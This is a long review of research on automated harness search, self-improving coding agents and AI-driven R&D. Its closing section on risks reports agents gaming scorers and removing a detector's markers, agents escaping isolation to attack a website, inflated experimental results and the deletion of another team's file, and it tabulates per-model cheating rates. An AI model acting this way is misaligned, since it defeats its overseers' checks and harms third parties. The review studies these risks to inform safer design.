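In parallel sampling, the model made five attempts and chose which one to submit, which beat a single attempt with all three models. Harness evolution did slightly worse on average than leaving the harness unchanged, mainly because GPT-5.4's score fell by 5.6 points. It scored 4.9 points below parallel sampling, with a standard error of up to about 2.8 points from the randomness of individual attempts, so parallel sampling is fairly likely to be better, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Harness scaling and parallel sampling scored too close to tell which is better.

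### What the tests change

Wang and colleagues then let every method use the tests to get feedback between attempts and to pick the final answer. The next table averages the results across the three models. The first column is the reported pass@1, which normally means the success rate of a single attempt. The second counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@5 (%) |
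|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Parallel sampling's pass@1 is 12.3 points higher than harness evolution's, but the two figures measure different things. The tests are used to identify a successful attempt whenever there is one, so parallel sampling's 82.0% is the share of tasks solved by at least one of five attempts, which is why both of its columns are the same. Harness evolution's 69.7% is the success rate of a single attempt with the chosen harness.

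On pass@5 the gap shrinks to 3 points. Most of it comes from GPT-5.4 mini, with which harness evolution scored 64.6% and parallel sampling 74.1%. Harness evolution was ahead with GPT-5.4, at 89.3% to 87.1%, and slightly behind with Opus. The pass@5 results still give no reason to prefer harness evolution, but they are much weaker evidence against it than the pass@1 results.

Parallel sampling gains much less without an oracle. Five attempts raised the score by 14.4 points when the tests picked the answer and by 4.1 when the model did. If hidden tests aren't available in real use, the smaller figure is the relevant one. The larger figure may be realistic for programming work that comes with a good test suite.

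Sequential refinement covered 5 points more than five independent attempts, evidently because the agent could read the test result of a failed attempt before trying again. Revision can therefore solve tasks that repeated independent attempts would not, at least with reliable feedback. Without the tests, refinement added only 1.1 points over a single attempt.

Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Opus did not change the overall result. Without tests, parallel sampling and harness scaling tied at 73.6%, and harness evolution reached 71.9%. With tests, harness scaling had the highest coverage at 94.4%, followed by sequential refinement at 93.1%, parallel sampling at 88.7% and harness evolution at 86.5%. Wang and colleagues consider harness scaling's lead to be within the variation between runs.

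### Harnesses on new tasks

A shared harness is attractive mainly because it can help on tasks outside the search. Wang and colleagues tested this by running harness evolution on 45 tasks, choosing the best harness on 10 others and measuring it on the remaining 34. The average score across the three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With ten rounds instead of five, Opus lost 0.3 points.

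The test used only 34 tasks, two runs and three models. The standard error of the average change could be as large as 4.8 points, so a modest real gain could have gone unnoticed. Ten validation tasks are also very few for choosing among harnesses.

The designers' edits suggest why the gains might not carry over. In harness scaling, many edits recorded the solution to a particular task. In one task, the agent had to recover a database from a damaged log, but it deleted the log by opening the database first. The designer added a rule to back up the database before opening it, and the next attempt passed. Designers gave shared harnesses more general advice, such as producing the required files early. Wang and colleagues found that the edits were individually sensible, but that the same core of hard tasks remained unsolved.

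A later study had better results on new tasks. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran its search on 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and tested on the other 450. With GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, the success rate on those 450 rose from 51.6% to 60.4% after five rounds. AHE started from the same harness and reached 54.7% after 20 rounds.

The designer in HarnessCompass may not write rules that mention a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair. Every rule must include a condition the agent can check on a task it has never seen. This restriction alone raised the score on new tasks to 58.4%. Adding the agent's reports of where the harness had hindered it improved the search score further but lowered the score on new tasks to 55.8%. A final step, which developed tools and written guidance separately and then merged the useful edits, raised the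 new-task score to 60.4%.

A gain of 8.8 points on 450 tasks is hard to attribute to chance, so harness search can produce improvements that carry over. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare the search with repeated sampling. They also started it from a bare command line, so it may have rediscovered features of established harnesses.

Five rounds may also be too few for a search to show its value. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), extending the search from 24 to 48 hours, and from 10 to 20 rounds, steadily improved the harnesses written by two models. This doesn't show that a longer search beats extra attempts on the same budget.

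### Unfamiliar games

Harness changes did much better on long games, which Wang and colleagues tested in the second half of their study. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score for each completed level is the square of the ratio of human to agent actions, capped at 1.15, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a human gets 25%.

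The starting point was VISTA, a harness built for visual games, with its long-term notes disabled. The agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game. In harness scaling, it could also change its own harness at any point while playing. The table shows average scores.

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sequential refinement) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
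| Its notes, tools, skills and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Letting the agent change the full harness improved the score by 79% with Opus and 81% with Terra. The score rose on 19 of the 25 games with Opus and on 18 with Terra, so the average gain did not come from a few lucky games. The number of completed levels rose by only about 37% with each model, and the rest of the gain came from using fewer actions.

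Most of the useful changes were small programs. In a symbol-matching game, Terra misread 5 × 5 symbols as 7 × 7. When it could only edit its notes, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions and filled the notes with failed combinations. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that read the symbols exactly and recognized them when rotated or reflected. It then completed all six levels in 256 actions.

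The budget here limits only actions in the game. Reasoning, inspecting the screen and running tools don't count toward it. With Opus, the full version made 169 harness operations per game, 132 of them runs of its own tools, compared with 24 operations when it could edit only its notes. The gain therefore shows that agents can make much better use of a limited number of moves, but a comparison at equal tokens could give a different result.

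EdgeBench, the other set of games, has a stricter budget. The agent has 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays a game, such as a dungeon crawler or a theme-park simulation, and time spent editing the harness counts toward the limit. Across five games, harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an average gain of about 11%. It scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons. With only two runs of each, this is moderate evidence.

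Wang and colleagues say the games might suit this approach because they are hard enough to leave room for improvement, differ from what the model learned in training, and return detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, a command line and a short prompt already suffice for most of the tasks the models can solve, so the remaining failures may come from the model. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in method. The game experiment tested changes made for one game at a time, so it doesn't show that a shared harness found on some games would help on others. It also had no parallel-sampling baseline.

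The room for improvement can also disappear quickly. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0.

### When a search pays for itself

A comparison at a matched budget counts the full cost of the search against the test tasks alone. But a team pays for the search once and can reuse the resulting procedure, while extra attempts cost the same on every task. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) describes this as a trade between fixed and variable costs, and notes that variable costs dominate as use increases.

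If harness evolution ran all 55 training and validation tasks in each of the five rounds of the held-out Terminal-Bench experiment, the search took 275 attempts. Each new task then takes one attempt, compared with five for parallel sampling. For n new tasks, the totals are 275 + n and 5n, so harness evolution uses fewer attempts overall once n reaches 69. Over 1,000 tasks, it would need 1,275 attempts instead of 5,000.

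This assumes that both methods are equally accurate. In that experiment the harness did not improve results on new tasks, and no amount of reuse can justify a search that finds no improvement. The HarnessCompass result is more encouraging because its gain applies to a single attempt at each new task. Once a harness improves results on held-out tasks, the number of times it is used matters a great deal.

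If a new procedure is as accurate as the old one but cheaper, the number of questions needed to break even is the cost of the search divided by the saving per question. The earlier estimate of AutoTTS's search cost, $110 to $260, includes generating the stored branches. At the same prices, and averaged over the four target models, the controller at β = 0.5 would break even after roughly 330 to 440 questions if it replaced SC@64. If it replaced ASC, it would need about eight times as many, roughly 2,600 to 3,500.

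Adapting a harness so that a cheaper model can do the work may pay off sooner. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) spends $20 on each search for such a harness and aims for agents that cost 90% less. If a task cost 50 cents with the large model, saving 45 cents per task would cover the search by the 45th task, provided the small model did the job equally well.

When accuracy changes too, the result depends on what a correct answer is worth. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* uses the cost per correct answer. Let F be the cost of the search, c₀ and a₀ the old procedure's cost per question and accuracy, and c and a the new ones. The new procedure has the lower cost per correct answer once the number of questions exceeds

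F / (a × c₀/a₀ − c)

If the denominator is zero or negative, the search never pays off. Suppose a $10 search raises accuracy from 70% to 77% and the cost per question from 1 cent to 1.05 cents. The denominator is then 0.05 cents, and the search pays off after 20,000 questions. If the new procedure cost 1.2 cents per question, the search would never pay off.

The study found that ADAS-style designs broke even after about 15,000 questions on two of four benchmarks and never broke even on the other two. But this criterion values a correct answer at only what it costs to get one with the old procedure. If each additional correct answer were worth a dollar, the $10 search in the example would pay for itself after 144 questions.

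The study also found that repeated independent attempts are a strong baseline for the designer itself. The selected agents averaged 52.2% on the test questions when the designer read all its earlier designs. They averaged 55.9%, and were cheaper to run, when it ignored those designs and started from the same seven hand-written agents each time.

Using one design for a whole type of task spreads the cost of designing it over many uses. *MetaAgent* (2025) compared this approach with AutoAgents, which designs a new system for each case, and found AutoAgents more expensive. Long games are an exception because a design made for a single game can be used many times within it. In ARC-AGI-3, Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran each about a dozen times.

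### One agent instead of several

Searches over workflows often produce a team of agents, where one drafts an answer, another criticizes it and a third combines the results. If they are all the same model with different prompts, one agent can take each role in turn in a single conversation.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested this with workflows that AFlow had found for GPT-4o mini. Average performance over six benchmarks was 78.9% with separate agents and 77.7% with a single agent, and the estimated cost was 35% lower with the single agent. The saving comes from the single agent reusing its key-value cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. Separate agents process much of the same text again.

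The costs are theoretical, because the experiment used a commercial service and assumed ideal reuse of the cache. On the open model Qwen3-8B, where the study measured waiting time, one agent took 53.5 seconds per problem and separate agents took 55.0. Changing the search had a larger effect than merging the agents. OneFlow, a variant of AFlow whose objective penalizes cost, found workflows that, even with separate agents, cost about a third as much and performed equally well.

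A single agent can't replace a team of different models in the same way, because different models don't share a cache. Such teams may be worth the compute they use. *FutureWeaver* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2025) plans which of several different agents to call within a fixed budget, and reports consistent gains over its baselines.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts, under the same limit on reasoning tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% over four models and two benchmarks, and the best team, a debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the lead narrowed to 42.6% against 42.3%. At 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate led by 8 points.

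Tran and Kiela support this with an argument from information theory. An agent computes its messages from the information it has, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the agent had. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as one that gets only the messages. Real models use long or confusing contexts imperfectly, so a team may do better. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team that worked through the question in steps did clearly better than the single agent.

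The simplest baseline is a single call to the model, and its score varies a lot by task. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares single calls with hand-written workflows and agents that choose their own steps, all using DeepSeek-V3.1. On a set of questions about a table of penguins, a single call scored 93%, the workflow 63% and the agent 72%, and the single call was also the cheapest. On questions about financial reports, the workflow scored 75%, a single call 62% and the agent 32%. On MedAgentBench, a set of medical-record tasks, the workflow scored 87% and a single call without tools scored zero, so sampling that call more often would be unlikely to help.

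## Which models can improve which, and whether the gains compound

One language model can improve another in three ways. The second model may reach the same accuracy with less computation. It may answer more questions correctly because a better inference procedure makes more use of its existing abilities. Or its weights may change, so that it does better even with the old procedure.

The strongest evidence on procedure search is that it can save computation. At its lower setting, AutoTTS matched the average accuracy of ASC with 35% fewer tokens, and most of Strategist's wins came from using less computation. There is also decent evidence that a search can get more correct answers out of a fixed model. For example, HarnessCompass gained 8.8 points on 450 new software repairs. No search changed the weights, so Qwen3-8B without its new controller is the same model as before.

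### Strong designers and weak targets

Claude Code designed the AutoTTS controllers for Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters, and GPT-6 designed Strategist's procedures for models with at most 4 billion. Either designer could answer many of the questions itself, and some of its knowledge can end up in the harness, as in the ALFWorld program that never called its target model. These studies show that a strong model can write useful programs for a much weaker one, but not that it could do the same for a model as strong as itself.

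When a model designs an inference procedure for itself, the results vary a lot. In Xu's study, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5 points with its own harness, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 with its own.

HarnessOpt-Bench, released in August 2026, compares models as designers. Ursekar and colleagues give each designer a simple Python harness, one target model and a limited number of test runs. The designer can study individual results on development questions but sees only an average score on validation questions. It decides what to change and when to test, then submits one harness for a final test on hidden questions. Its result is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

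g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A harness that goes from 40% to 70% has a g of 0.5, because it has gained half of the missing 60 points.

Five designers each worked on four benchmarks with three coding harnesses, with three runs per combination, for 180 runs in total. The table shows g in percent, averaged over the two coding harnesses that all five designers used.

| Designer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
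|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.5 | 33.5 | 16.0 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.5 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 24.0 | 6.5 | 15.0 |

Opus 5 is clearly the best designer and Terra clearly the worst. The runs vary too much to rank the three in between.

Even Opus 5's harnesses did not always beat those that people had already written. When their scores are converted back into accuracy, they averaged 76.9% on OfficeQA and 73.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly above the best of five existing harnesses (73.4% and 70.1%). They averaged 41.9% on Terminal-Bench and 38.0% on GAIA, well below the best existing ones (60.7% and 50.8%).

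The starting harness matters at least as much as the designer. Ursekar and colleagues repeated the experiment on two benchmarks, with three starting points for each. This table converts their average gains into accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Before | After, average of all designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Non-working stub | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5 | 56.1 |
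| GAIA | Working research agent | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Non-working stub | 0.0 | 30.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1 | 34.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0 | 39.2 |

On GAIA, designers that started from the stub reached about half the accuracy of the unmodified research agent, and those that started from the research agent added less than a point. (OpenCode scored 60.7% on Terminal-Bench when run unmodified and 38.0% as a starting harness, perhaps because the benchmark requires candidates in Python.) Gains shrink as the starting harness improves, even as a share of the remaining room for improvement. This is a bad sign for compounding, because each successful round gives the next one a stronger starting harness.

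The designer's model seems to matter more than its harness. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases of Claude Opus and five of GPT, from November 2025 to July 2026, and the last release in each series was a clearly better designer than the first. The models gained no consistent advantage from working in the coding harness their developer had built for them. That harness beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and the much simpler mini-swe-agent in only 6 of 20. If a polished harness doesn't make a model a better designer, improving the designer's harness is not an obvious way to start a self-reinforcing loop.

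The designers also used traces far less than Meta-Harness did. Only 7 of the 180 runs requested full traces, and designers that spent more of their actions reading results tended to gain less. This is only a correlation, and a designer that is making little progress may well read more.

On three of the four benchmarks, every harness kept only part of its gain when Ursekar and colleagues ran it with other target models. On GAIA, the starting stub doesn't work with any model, so any functioning harness counts as a gain.

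### A target that left no room

Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026), in *Task-CoEvolve*, set out to make harness search cheaper. Most test tasks don't help to rank candidates, because either all the candidates solve them or none do. Their method therefore tests each candidate on a small sample of tasks and favors those on which earlier candidates disagreed. A task with a success rate of p over n earlier results gets the weight

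max(p(1 − p), ℓ) + 0.025/√n

where ℓ is 0.125 if no candidate has solved the task and 0 otherwise. After four results, a task that half the candidates solved has a weight of 0.2625, one that nobody solved has 0.1375, and one that everybody solved has 0.0125. Statistical corrections then make scores from different samples comparable.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the target model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, testing on 20% of the tasks cut the cost of the search from $117 to $30. The chosen harness scored 61.8%, compared with 62.9% for a full search. Miyai and colleagues also repeated the original Meta-Harness search on text classification three times. The runs averaged 48.6%, the same average as originally reported, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so that result at least does not depend on one lucky search.

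They then ran full searches on Terminal-Bench for three target models, with ten candidates each.

| Tasks solved (%) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 70.8 | 52.8 | 34.8 |
| Best candidate | 70.8 | 62.9 | 42.7 |

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best candidate tied with the starting harness, and the other nine scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. If all ten were as good as the starting harness, the best of their noisy scores on the same 89 tasks would normally beat its score by luck, so most of them were probably worse. Picking the highest score also inflates the measured gains of the two weaker models.

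Miyai and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less scaffolding. This fits their three results but can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 gained a lot from HarnessCompass, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised its score on unfamiliar games by 79% when it could write its own tools. Gains seem to depend on the gap between what a model can do and what its current harness lets it do. That gap is small for a strong model with a good harness on a familiar benchmark.

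### Programs that rewrite themselves

The idea of applying a search to itself is older than most of the systems described so far. The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, dates from 2023. It starts with an improver, a program that takes another program s and a scoring function u, calls a language model, and returns a better version of s. An improver I is itself a program, so it can have a score too, namely the average score of the programs it produces:

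û(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s))

STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve:

new improver = I(û, I)

The model's weights stay the same throughout. According to the summary in *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from one iteration to the next when GPT-4 did the rewriting and fell when weaker models did. Xu found a similar split between GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna three years later. A model apparently has to be good enough at editing programs for self-application to help, and below that level each round adds new faults.

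The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, applies the idea to whole coding agents. It keeps an archive of agents and selects a parent based on its performance and how many descendants it has. The parent edits its own code to produce a child, and the system tests the child on programming benchmarks before adding it to the archive. Because the archive keeps many different agents, a modification that looks mediocre at first can still lead to better agents later. The best agent's reported score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages.

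The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents that are better at programming are also better at improving other agents. This is plausible because editing an agent is a programming task, but the benchmarks measure only programming ability. The rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new versions to keep also stay fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes more of the process editable by combining the agent that solves tasks and the agent that modifies it into one program. In one run, the system began measuring its own performance, diagnosing faults and storing lessons for later generations without being told to. These behaviors are sensible for a system that improves agents, but they don't establish that later improvements will be larger or easier to make.

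### Training a model to edit its own harness

In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, or HASE, the same model solves the tasks, edits the harness and learns from the results. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, used Qwen3-8B, with no stronger designer. On each training task, the model can read and overwrite a few harness files before it submits an answer. An edit affects only that attempt, and reinforcement learning rewards the answer, never the edit itself. An edit from harness h to h′ earns a score of

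max(0, reward with h′ − reward with h)

on that one task. Edits with a positive score go into a pool. At the end of each phase, the software tests the most promising ones on validation questions, and the best becomes part of the harness for all later attempts. Meanwhile, training keeps updating the weights.

Luo and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B reached 87.0% on the disease-diagnosis dataset from the Meta-Harness study with a harness it designed itself, compared with 59.4% when given only five examples. Meta-Harness had reached 86.8% with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as the target model and Claude Code as the designer. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore design a good harness for itself, at least on this dataset. But five examples are a weak baseline. Miyai and colleagues got 84.9% on the same dataset with GPT-OSS-120B by putting all the training examples in the prompt, without any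 search. Diagnosis is also the easiest of the three datasets in the Meta-Harness study, and Luo and colleagues did not report results on the other two.

One experiment compared frozen weights with updated weights on a geometry problem where the goal is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The score leveled off at 0.0219 with frozen weights but reached 0.0361 with training, which is 65% higher. The comparison appears to rest on one run of each version, but the difference is large.

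HASE is one of the few systems that change a model's harness and weights together, but its results don't show that the model got better at designing harnesses. On the diagnosis task, the number of edits per attempt rose from 1.1 to 2.4 after the first phase, then stayed about the same for three more phases. Luo and colleagues did not test whether an edit from the last phase helped more than one from the first. A direct test would be to give the original and trained Qwen3-8B the same new task and editing budget, then compare the harnesses they write.

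### What compounding would require

Gains compound only if something from each round makes the designer better at designing. If a fixed designer revises one controller ten times, each revision may raise the score, but the gains don't compound because the same designer makes every revision. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) frames the question as whether a retained modification changes how the system produces the next one.

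The controller designed in AutoTTS can't improve the model that designed it. It works by voting on short answers from Qwen3, but the designer writes several hundred lines of Python, and two such programs will almost never match exactly. Harnesses for coding agents are better candidates for improving their own designer, because the designer is also a coding agent.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a formal test for positive recursive gain. When one system helps produce a successor, the step shows positive recursive gain if the successor can then achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work, or a greater one with the same resources. The test has to measure each improvement relative to the system that produced it, since otherwise a later system might look better only because it started closer to a fixed target.

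*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether gains compound. It compares two versions of a self-improving system, one of which also revises its own improvement process between rounds. That version gained about 50% more per round and took 1.5 fewer rounds to reach a total gain of 20 points. But its gain per round fell from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth, while the other version's fell from 4.9 to 0.7.

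If each round's gain is r times the one before, and the latest gain is g, then for r below 1 all future rounds together add

g × r / (1 − r)

With revisions to the improver, the gain per round fell from 7.2 to 1.4 points over three rounds, so r is about 0.58. Extrapolating roughly, all the rounds after the fifth would add another 1.9 points in total. Without the revisions, r is about 0.52 and the remaining gain is 0.8 points. Revising the improver evidently made the gains larger, but they still shrank from round to round. Explosive compounding would require r above 1. The study describes the result as a later plateau and a higher ceiling, although it also uses the word "compounding".

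Gains can shrink even while the improver is still getting better, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. A test for this could give the improvers from rounds one and five the same fresh harness and the same budget, then compare how much each one improves it. HarnessOpt-Bench would suit this test well, since it already scores designers from a common starting point.

Stored experience helped later searches in Strategist and PersonTTS, but an ADAS-style designer produced better agents when it ignored its own earlier designs.

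### Agents that change training

TTT-Discover does change the model's weights, but only to solve one problem at a time. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* describes training GPT-OSS-120B on its own attempts at a scientific problem, for a few hundred dollars. Because the aim is one excellent solution, the training favors the most promising attempts over good average performance. The method found new best results on Erdős's minimum overlap problem and wrote GPU programs up to twice as fast as earlier ones. The lasting product is the solution, and the trained model doesn't need to be better at anything else.

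Some solutions do speed up training. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, so Gemini models helped produce their successors. But the gains compound weakly, because a 1% saving allows only about 1% more training, which would hardly make the next Gemini a noticeably better designer.

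Agents have achieved larger savings on small models. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes an agent that spent about two days editing Andrej Karpathy's code for training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by about 11%. Contributors to a public contest with a similar goal have cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024, over 77 records. AI systems helped with four recent records.

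The company Prime Intellect ran a range of newer models on a related contest without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest at tasks ranging from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

PostTrainBench tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions. An agent gets four small models with up to 4 billion parameters, one H100 GPU and ten hours. Maxim AI's *PostTrainBench* reports that the raw models average 7.5% on its tests and the versions their developers released average 51.1%, though the developers had far more than ten hours on one GPU. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% at best. However, *To Train or To Game* notes that showing the raw models a few examples gives 18.1%. About two thirds of the agent's gain was therefore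 available without changing any weights, since the raw models often fail by answering in the wrong format.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 81-page system card for these models doesn't mention this. As in procedure search, the stronger model worked on the weaker one.

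### Inventing a method

All of these agents had a metric to raise. In two studies from 2026, agents had to do more than that. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

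On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training time, and excluding gains obtained outside the task's rules, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score.

SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on a partial version of SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up. Neither fully matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when given the paper's text, so thinking of the method is only part of the difficulty. This evidence covers one method and only a few models, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

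Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to GPUs. The human authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to those the humans had taken. But they dropped these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and they spent less than half of their credits. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

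The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and there were only two projects. Still, the failures would matter for compounding, because a designer that abandons good ideas too soon and leaves its budget unused will not gain much from a larger budget. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports a more recent test, from November 2026, in which five models fell short of the target on 25 machine learning research problems for which they had to devise their own experiments and measures.

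Agents could speed up research a good deal without being able to do all of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the Kirgis study, invokes Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Making half of the work a hundred times faster only doubles the overall pace, while speeding up 90% of it by the same amount makes the overall pace about nine times faster.

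METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on internal data and interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which suggests that such effects are already large. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI doing research and development probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it from continuing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

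This is much better evidence of a feedback loop than anything in the studies of procedure search, but it covers a whole company's work, including data, engineering and training. It is also compatible with the agents' failures at independent research. By Amdahl's law, AI could make research 1.5 times faster by doing just a third of the work almost instantly, while people still choose the questions and judge the results.

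## Risks inside the search

A search keeps the procedure that scores highest, so the designer may find a way to raise the score without improving the answers, or the target model may lose useful behavior that the score doesn't measure. Either can happen without any intent to cheat, because a program that exploits a flaw by accident gets the same score as one that does it on purpose.

### Access to the answers and the scoring code

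In AutoTTS, the designer works in the same codebase as the evaluator, the software that scores its controllers. Zheng, Liu and colleagues tell the designer to start by reading the evaluator. They forbid it to edit the evaluator or the data, look at the correct answers, or write answers into a controller. AutoTTS restores the controller file from a template before each round, but the instructions describe no such reset for the evaluator.

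The limit of five actions also depends partly on the designer following instructions. A controller is a Python class that receives a question object, and the designer has to restrict itself to a few listed functions. Python doesn't normally stop a class from reading other data in memory or on disk. The published controller follows the rules, since it only starts and advances branches. But its code can't show whether the designer consulted the correct answers when choosing the 24 constants. Checking this would require a log of the files the designer opened.

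In PersonTTS, the designer only submits candidates, and other software checks, runs and scores them. Wang, Liu and colleagues also withhold the correct answers from the controller. This arrangement is better, and it adds little work because the replay software is needed anyway.

Separation works only if the designer can't get around it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Their task was hacking, so they were more likely to try this than an agent writing a voting rule.

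### Programs that exploit the scorer

A flawed scorer can mislead a search even if nobody tampers with it. Luo and colleagues gave HASE, the system that trains Qwen3-8B to edit its own harness, a circle-packing scorer that did not check whether circles overlapped or extended outside the square. The model reached a score of 35.46 with a packing whose true score was 0. The best valid packing in the study scored 2.636.

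HASE lets the model repair this scorer, but it uses a second scorer that the model can't edit. At the end of each phase, the software compares the two and saves any solution they disagree on. It accepts a repair only if the repaired scorer gets more of these saved cases right without breaking others. The first repair added the missing checks. A later packing then passed the repaired scorer but failed the second scorer, because the repair allowed overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸ and the task allows only 10⁻¹².

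The first error was obvious from the score alone. The second would probably have gone unnoticed without the outside scorer, because an overlap that small adds almost nothing to the score and could easily come from rounding.

HASE also updates the model's weights, so for the first two phases it rewarded Qwen3-8B for invalid packings. Those rewards could have lasting effects on the model. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A search that doesn't update any weights avoids this risk.

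The 2025 paper "Darwin Gödel Machine" describes a more direct case of gaming. The researchers wanted a coding agent to stop making false claims about the tools it had used, and they scored it with an automatic detector. One version of the agent got a high score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's cheating benchmark gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

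A search gives the designer many opportunities to cheat. If it cheats in any one round with probability p, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 20 rounds is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

The table applies this formula to some of the published rates.

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) | Chance of a cheat in 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 | 57 |
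| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 | 95 |

Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) did much worse. Claude Opus 5 is of particular interest because it was the best designer in HarnessOpt-Bench.

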